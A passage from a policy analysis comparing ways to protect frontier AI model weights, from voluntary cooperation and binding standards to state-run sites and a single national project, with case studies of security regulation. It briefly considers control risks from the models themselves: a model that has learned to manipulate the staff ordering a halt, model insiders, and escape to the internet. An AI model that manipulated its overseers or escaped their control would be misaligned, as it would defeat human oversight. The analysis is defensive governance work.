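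Moving AI weights into a nuclear laboratory might deter some thieves, because American officials could mistake the theft of a commercial model there for preparations to attack nuclear systems. But the move would also increase the risk that such a mistake starts a dangerous confrontation.

CSIS recommends strict identity checks for all Science Cloud users and would keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Keeping it there would protect it best, but outside partners would then lack some of the material that attracts AI companies to the laboratories.

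## How much of that protection requires state control

At Los Alamos, a private company's model runs under government guard, though the government does not own the company. A state could extend much of the protection it can offer to other private labs in a similar way. Arrangements differ in who has the final say over the weights, the staff and whether to shut the model down.

### Four ways to divide the work

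| | Who holds the weights | Who vets staff | Who can inspect | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | The company | The company, with government clearances for a few people | Testers whom the company admits | The company |
| Binding security standards | The company | The company, to a required standard | A regulator with a right of entry | The company or the regulator |
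| Private development at state-run sites | The company owns them, but the best models stay on a government site | The government, for everyone on the site | The site's security staff, at any time | The company, or the government by closing the site |
| Single national project | The state | The government, for everyone | Internal auditors, inspectors general and Congress | The project's leaders and the president |

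The United States still relied mostly on voluntary cooperation in December 2026. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October, says that no American authority has the legal power to halt frontier AI before it becomes too dangerous. The export controls of June 2026 did interrupt access to two finished Anthropic models, but export rules are poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the country. A company can delay its own training, but nothing obliges its competitors to do the same. Anthropic, for example, has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

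Under voluntary cooperation, a company can also choose its own inspectors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article, says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An inspector paid that much by the company it inspects may still be honest, but outsiders have less reason to trust its reports.

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says the rules could include independent audits and government power to block training or releases. According to Hot Air, which opposes the plan, testers would also try to get past the defences around weights and algorithmic secrets. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that start-ups, unlike large labs, can't absorb the cost of such rules.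 If he is right, strict standards would leave fewer labs and move the industry somewhat closer to a single project.

Nevo proposes government-owned SL5 data centres, which the state would run. A company could move only the weights of its best models there and keep its customers and less dangerous models elsewhere. Much would depend on the contract, because an agency that guards a site can gradually gain control over the work done there.

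### What existing security rules have achieved

American companies already protect reactors, dangerous chemicals and military secrets under rules that outside bodies enforce. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares seven sets of such rules. They cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, and contractors that handle classified or sensitive defence information. The study's list of cases also includes an eighth set, for cloud companies that serve federal agencies. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

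They found that companies complied best when the overseer had enough legal power, staff and expertise, the requirements were clear, someone checked independently, and failure had consequences. Past failures show why these conditions matter. For years, some companies did not fully follow the voluntary electricity grid standards run by NERC, an industry body, until Congress gave it the power to impose penalties in 2005. The office that enforces the health-record rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

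Government overseers can also fall behind. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites for more than a decade, and the law behind its chemical security programme expired in 2023. When overseers find a failure, they usually ask for a repair plan first and save penalties for serious or repeated failures.

This is good evidence about how to make companies comply, but weaker evidence about whether compliance stops spies. Mitch and colleagues could not find enough public data to say which approach produces the best security, and they spoke to few current AI lab employees. Defence contractors have lost secrets to China. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data about American military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors. That conspiracy ran from 2008 to 2014, mostly before the Pentagon tightened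 its rules.

There are few frontier AI labs, so inspectors could get to know each one, which is impossible with the million or more organisations under the health-record rules. Common standards would also reassure a careful lab that rivals could not gain an advantage by skimping on security. But many of the standards don't exist yet. The researchers compared 126 of RAND's measures for protecting weights with five existing standards and found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights.

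Mitch and colleagues also sketch a possible AI regulator, a new institute in the Commerce Department that would apply its toughest rules to labs that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Labs would report serious security incidents within 72 hours, and the institute could inspect their sites, send in NSA or CISA testers, and suspend training. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because distillation can produce a capable model with much less of it.

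In this sketch, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by, for example, $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the fine would take 198 days to reach the $1 billion limit. The power to suspend training would therefore probably matter more than the fines.

Even this regulator would aim only for roughly SL3 and SL4. The study asks for the equivalent of SL5 only in a separate scheme for companies whose models handle secret and top-secret government data. That scheme would close a gap that now lets a company put a copy of its model on an approved government cloud without applying the same controls to the systems where it built the model. A spy can therefore target the original instead of the better-guarded copy.

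### Sharing warnings without taking control

The government can warn a lab about spies without owning it, as the FBI showed at GE Aviation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes several ways to make such help routine. CISA already runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which has held AI security exercises with companies and could share more intelligence with frontier labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could be the single point of contact for the security agencies. A more ambitious option is a dedicated centre where labs and agencies pool information about threats, as some other industries do.

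Labs and the agencies would have to share information with each other, because labs see attacks that the agencies don't. CSET also wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how companies could reach the highest levels of security. It warns that reaching those levels could take years, partly because a model in wide public use is hard to protect.

Secrecy is the main limit on what agencies can tell labs, because a warning can reveal that the NSA is reading a foreign service's messages or that someone inside the service is an informant. CSET argues that agencies can at least share what they have learned from running secure facilities. Mitch and colleagues suggest "tearlines", short declassified extracts that describe a threat but not how the government discovered it. The government could also clear a few of a lab's employees to see the full report, but they would have to read it in a secure room and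 could not share it with uncleared colleagues who might have to act on it.

People told the RAND researchers that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. One person from industry wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often get themselves, and more assessments of what foreign states were trying to do. The study recommends giving one agency the lead and asking labs what they need before creating another centre, so that it doesn't go unused.

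Government security testers could be more useful than another stream of alerts. CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences by imitating a foreign state's hackers, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. A private lab could invite the same testers in without giving up control.

### A safer design for a single project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make the project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise. She proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts. They mostly concern the risk of losing control of a model, but several would also help protect against insiders and officials.

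| Feature | How it would work | Does it need a single project? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at set intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a listed dangerous ability appears | No, a law could require it |
| Pauses | Junior staff can stop a training run, and the president can order a halt | Partly |
| Board | Civilian experts can refuse permission to train or use a model | No, a regulator could have the same power |
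| Audit | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the danger | No |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office follows China's progress and prepares for events such as stolen weights or an internal coup | No, though private labs would have to cooperate |
| Verification | Researchers develop ways to check that other countries obey a treaty | No |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much authority AI researchers may have | No, though a regulator would have to check several labs |

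The pause benefits most from centralisation. A single project can adopt danger thresholds without worrying that a less careful American company will overtake it. A law that set the same thresholds for every company could achieve much of this if the government enforced it. Neither approach would end the race with China, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that fear of losing could tempt a national project to tolerate more danger.

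The president could also order a halt more directly in a state project, though it would not take effect instantly. The data centres would have no outside connection, so a designated person on site would have to carry it out. While on duty, that person should have no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Letting junior staff stop a run could allow a foreign agent to sabotage it with a false safety alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a senior official to approve any pause longer than an hour.

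She would keep the treaty-verification work outside the core project, perhaps at a national laboratory. That work reveals little about how to build a powerful model, so staff would need less stringent clearances and could work with foreign experts. Amodei's latest proposals also show that limits on automated research don't require a merger. Ya Libnan reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one.

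### What only a national project could offer

There is a serious security argument for a national project, although calls to nationalise AI companies, such as Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), often have little to do with espionage.

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service has found a way into equipment that every frontier lab uses. The head of a national project could have the machines disconnected that afternoon. A private lab might act just as quickly, but it might also hesitate because it doubted the warning or was days away from an important launch. In RAND's sketch, the regulator would typically give a lab 30 days to repair a critical failure. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block training only after a defined administrative process. During either delay, a spy could copy files while the company argued with the government.

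In a national project, one person could also command the guards, the network staff and the researchers. Nobody would have to negotiate over who pays for a repair or which company's launch has to wait. Everyone on the project would have a clearance, so far more of them could see classified warnings, subject to need-to-know.

State-run sites would also offer most of these advantages. Their staff would have clearances and the government would command the guards, while the companies remained separate. Congress could also give a regulator emergency powers to disconnect a lab before hearing its objections. A full national project would add security mainly by removing the company's commercial interests and its right to refuse. That would matter if companies resisted necessary precautions, but much less if they already wanted the government's help.

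A single commander also doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches the right person. OpenAI is one company, yet in July 2026 the leaders handling a security incident did not understand what another OpenAI team had seen in May.

### What a national project would lose

The first disadvantage of having only one project is the lack of a backup. If a saboteur corrupts its training data, or its director makes a disastrous security decision, no other American lab has a comparable model. A mistake in a rule for private labs could also affect all of them, but each would still have its own staff and systems, and one might notice the problem.

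Independent inspection would also be harder under state control, and RAND's case studies suggest that security suffers without it. Contractors that assessed their own security missed basic weaknesses, and a government that inspects itself could do the same. American nuclear law already treats private and public operators differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a private reactor's licence, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons facilities, can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject.

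Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board binding powers for this reason. That would help, but the president would still nominate the board's members and could put pressure on them. Outsiders would also have no second lab for comparison. If three companies report very different numbers of break-in attempts, the one with the lowest figure may not be looking hard enough. With a single project, a low figure could mean good security or poor detection.

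One security benefit of merging the labs is that it would remove the competitive pressure to cut corners, at least inside the United States. Binding standards could also reduce that pressure, and would leave the other labs in place as a check.

### The dangerous period of a takeover

Even if a finished national project were safer, the government would first have to build it out of labs that foreign services may already have penetrated. A rival would probably learn about the plan from the public debate, months before the new defences were ready. If it had an agent who was unlikely to get a clearance, it would have a strong reason to use that agent before the takeover. It might also exploit software flaws it had been saving, because the government was about to replace the systems they affect.

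Staff who objected to the takeover or could not get clearances would leave at the same time. The government could cut off everyone without a clearance on the first day, but it might then lose people who know how to keep the systems running. If it let them stay during months of vetting, it would be trusting people it had not yet checked.

Evidence from other takeovers supports some of these fears. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he laid off about half its staff, and its chief information security officer resigned within two weeks. A government would presumably try harder to keep such people, but it could not force them to stay.

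Joining two networks can also bring in an intruder who is already inside one of them. Hackers broke into the hotel group Starwood in 2014. Marriott, a larger hotel group, bought Starwood in 2016 and did not discover the intrusion until 2018. By then the hackers had reached the records of more than 300 million guests. American officials blamed China.

Merging projects can also bring in spies. Klaus Fuchs joined the American atomic bomb project when Britain and the United States combined their work in 1943, and the Americans relied on Britain's background checks. A national AI project that took over three companies' staff in a hurry could likewise accept the companies' old checks.

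In 2021 the FBI warned that ransomware gangs were using the timing of mergers to choose victims and pressure them. This is weaker evidence that foreign intelligence services do the same, because they want secrets more than money.

Large government mergers can take years to settle. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies in 2003, and a congressional committee gave it a failing grade for computer security in each of its first three years. Several older departments failed too, so the merger was not necessarily the cause. Britain had a simpler task in 2021, when it took direct control of the company that runs its nuclear weapons laboratory. Unlike at the private AI labs, the government already owned the site and the staff already worked under its secrecy rules.

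None of these cases involved moving model weights. The files could fit on a few drives, and couriers could carry them under guard. Finding every other copy would be harder, since weights may remain in backups, on test machines and with cloud suppliers. Each lab would probably need to keep its old systems running for customers while engineers set up the new ones, so there would temporarily be more copies to protect.

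An example with invented numbers shows how much risk a bad transition could add. Suppose the companies together face a 27% chance of at least one theft each year, a finished national project would face 15%, and the chance during the year of the merger is 40%. The merger would add 13 percentage points of risk in its first year and remove 12 in each later year. It would take a little over two years from the start of the merger to make up for the added risk, even if a theft from the project did no more harm than a theft from a company. Two years is a long time in AI, and the models at risk during the merger might be the most important ones.

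The government could reduce the danger by leaving old models where they are and training only the next one at a new site, with staff it has already cleared. It could also keep the companies' networks apart until investigators had searched each one for intruders. Both steps would delay the benefits of unified command. They also resemble Nevo's proposal for state-run sites, and a government could start with such sites and never complete the takeover.

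### How the arrangements compare

The table compares each arrangement with the position of the leading American labs in late 2026. "Fair" evidence means several documented cases in similar settings, "weak" means a few cases or expert opinion, and "theory" means reasoning alone. The entries for state-run sites apply when each company has its own site. A site shared by several companies would attract spies much as a national project would.

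| Risk | More voluntary cooperation | Binding standards | State-run sites | National project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by lesser actors | Slightly lower (weak) | Lower (fair) | Much lower (weak) | Much lower once the transition is over (weak) |
| Theft by a leading state | Slightly lower (weak) | Somewhat lower (weak) | Lower (weak) | Could rise or fall (theory) |
| Human insiders | Little change (weak) | Slightly lower (weak) | Lower for weights, little change for methods (weak) | Could rise or fall, with better vetting but more people and keener recruiters (fair) |
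| Model insiders | Slightly lower if labs share reports of incidents (weak) | Lower if the rules cover models as well as people (theory) | Lower risk of escape to the internet (weak) | Lower risk of escape (weak), higher risk of a hidden or shared failure (theory) |
| Misuse by officials | Little change (weak) | Slightly higher (theory) | Higher (theory) | Much higher (fair for snooping, theory for a seizure of power) |
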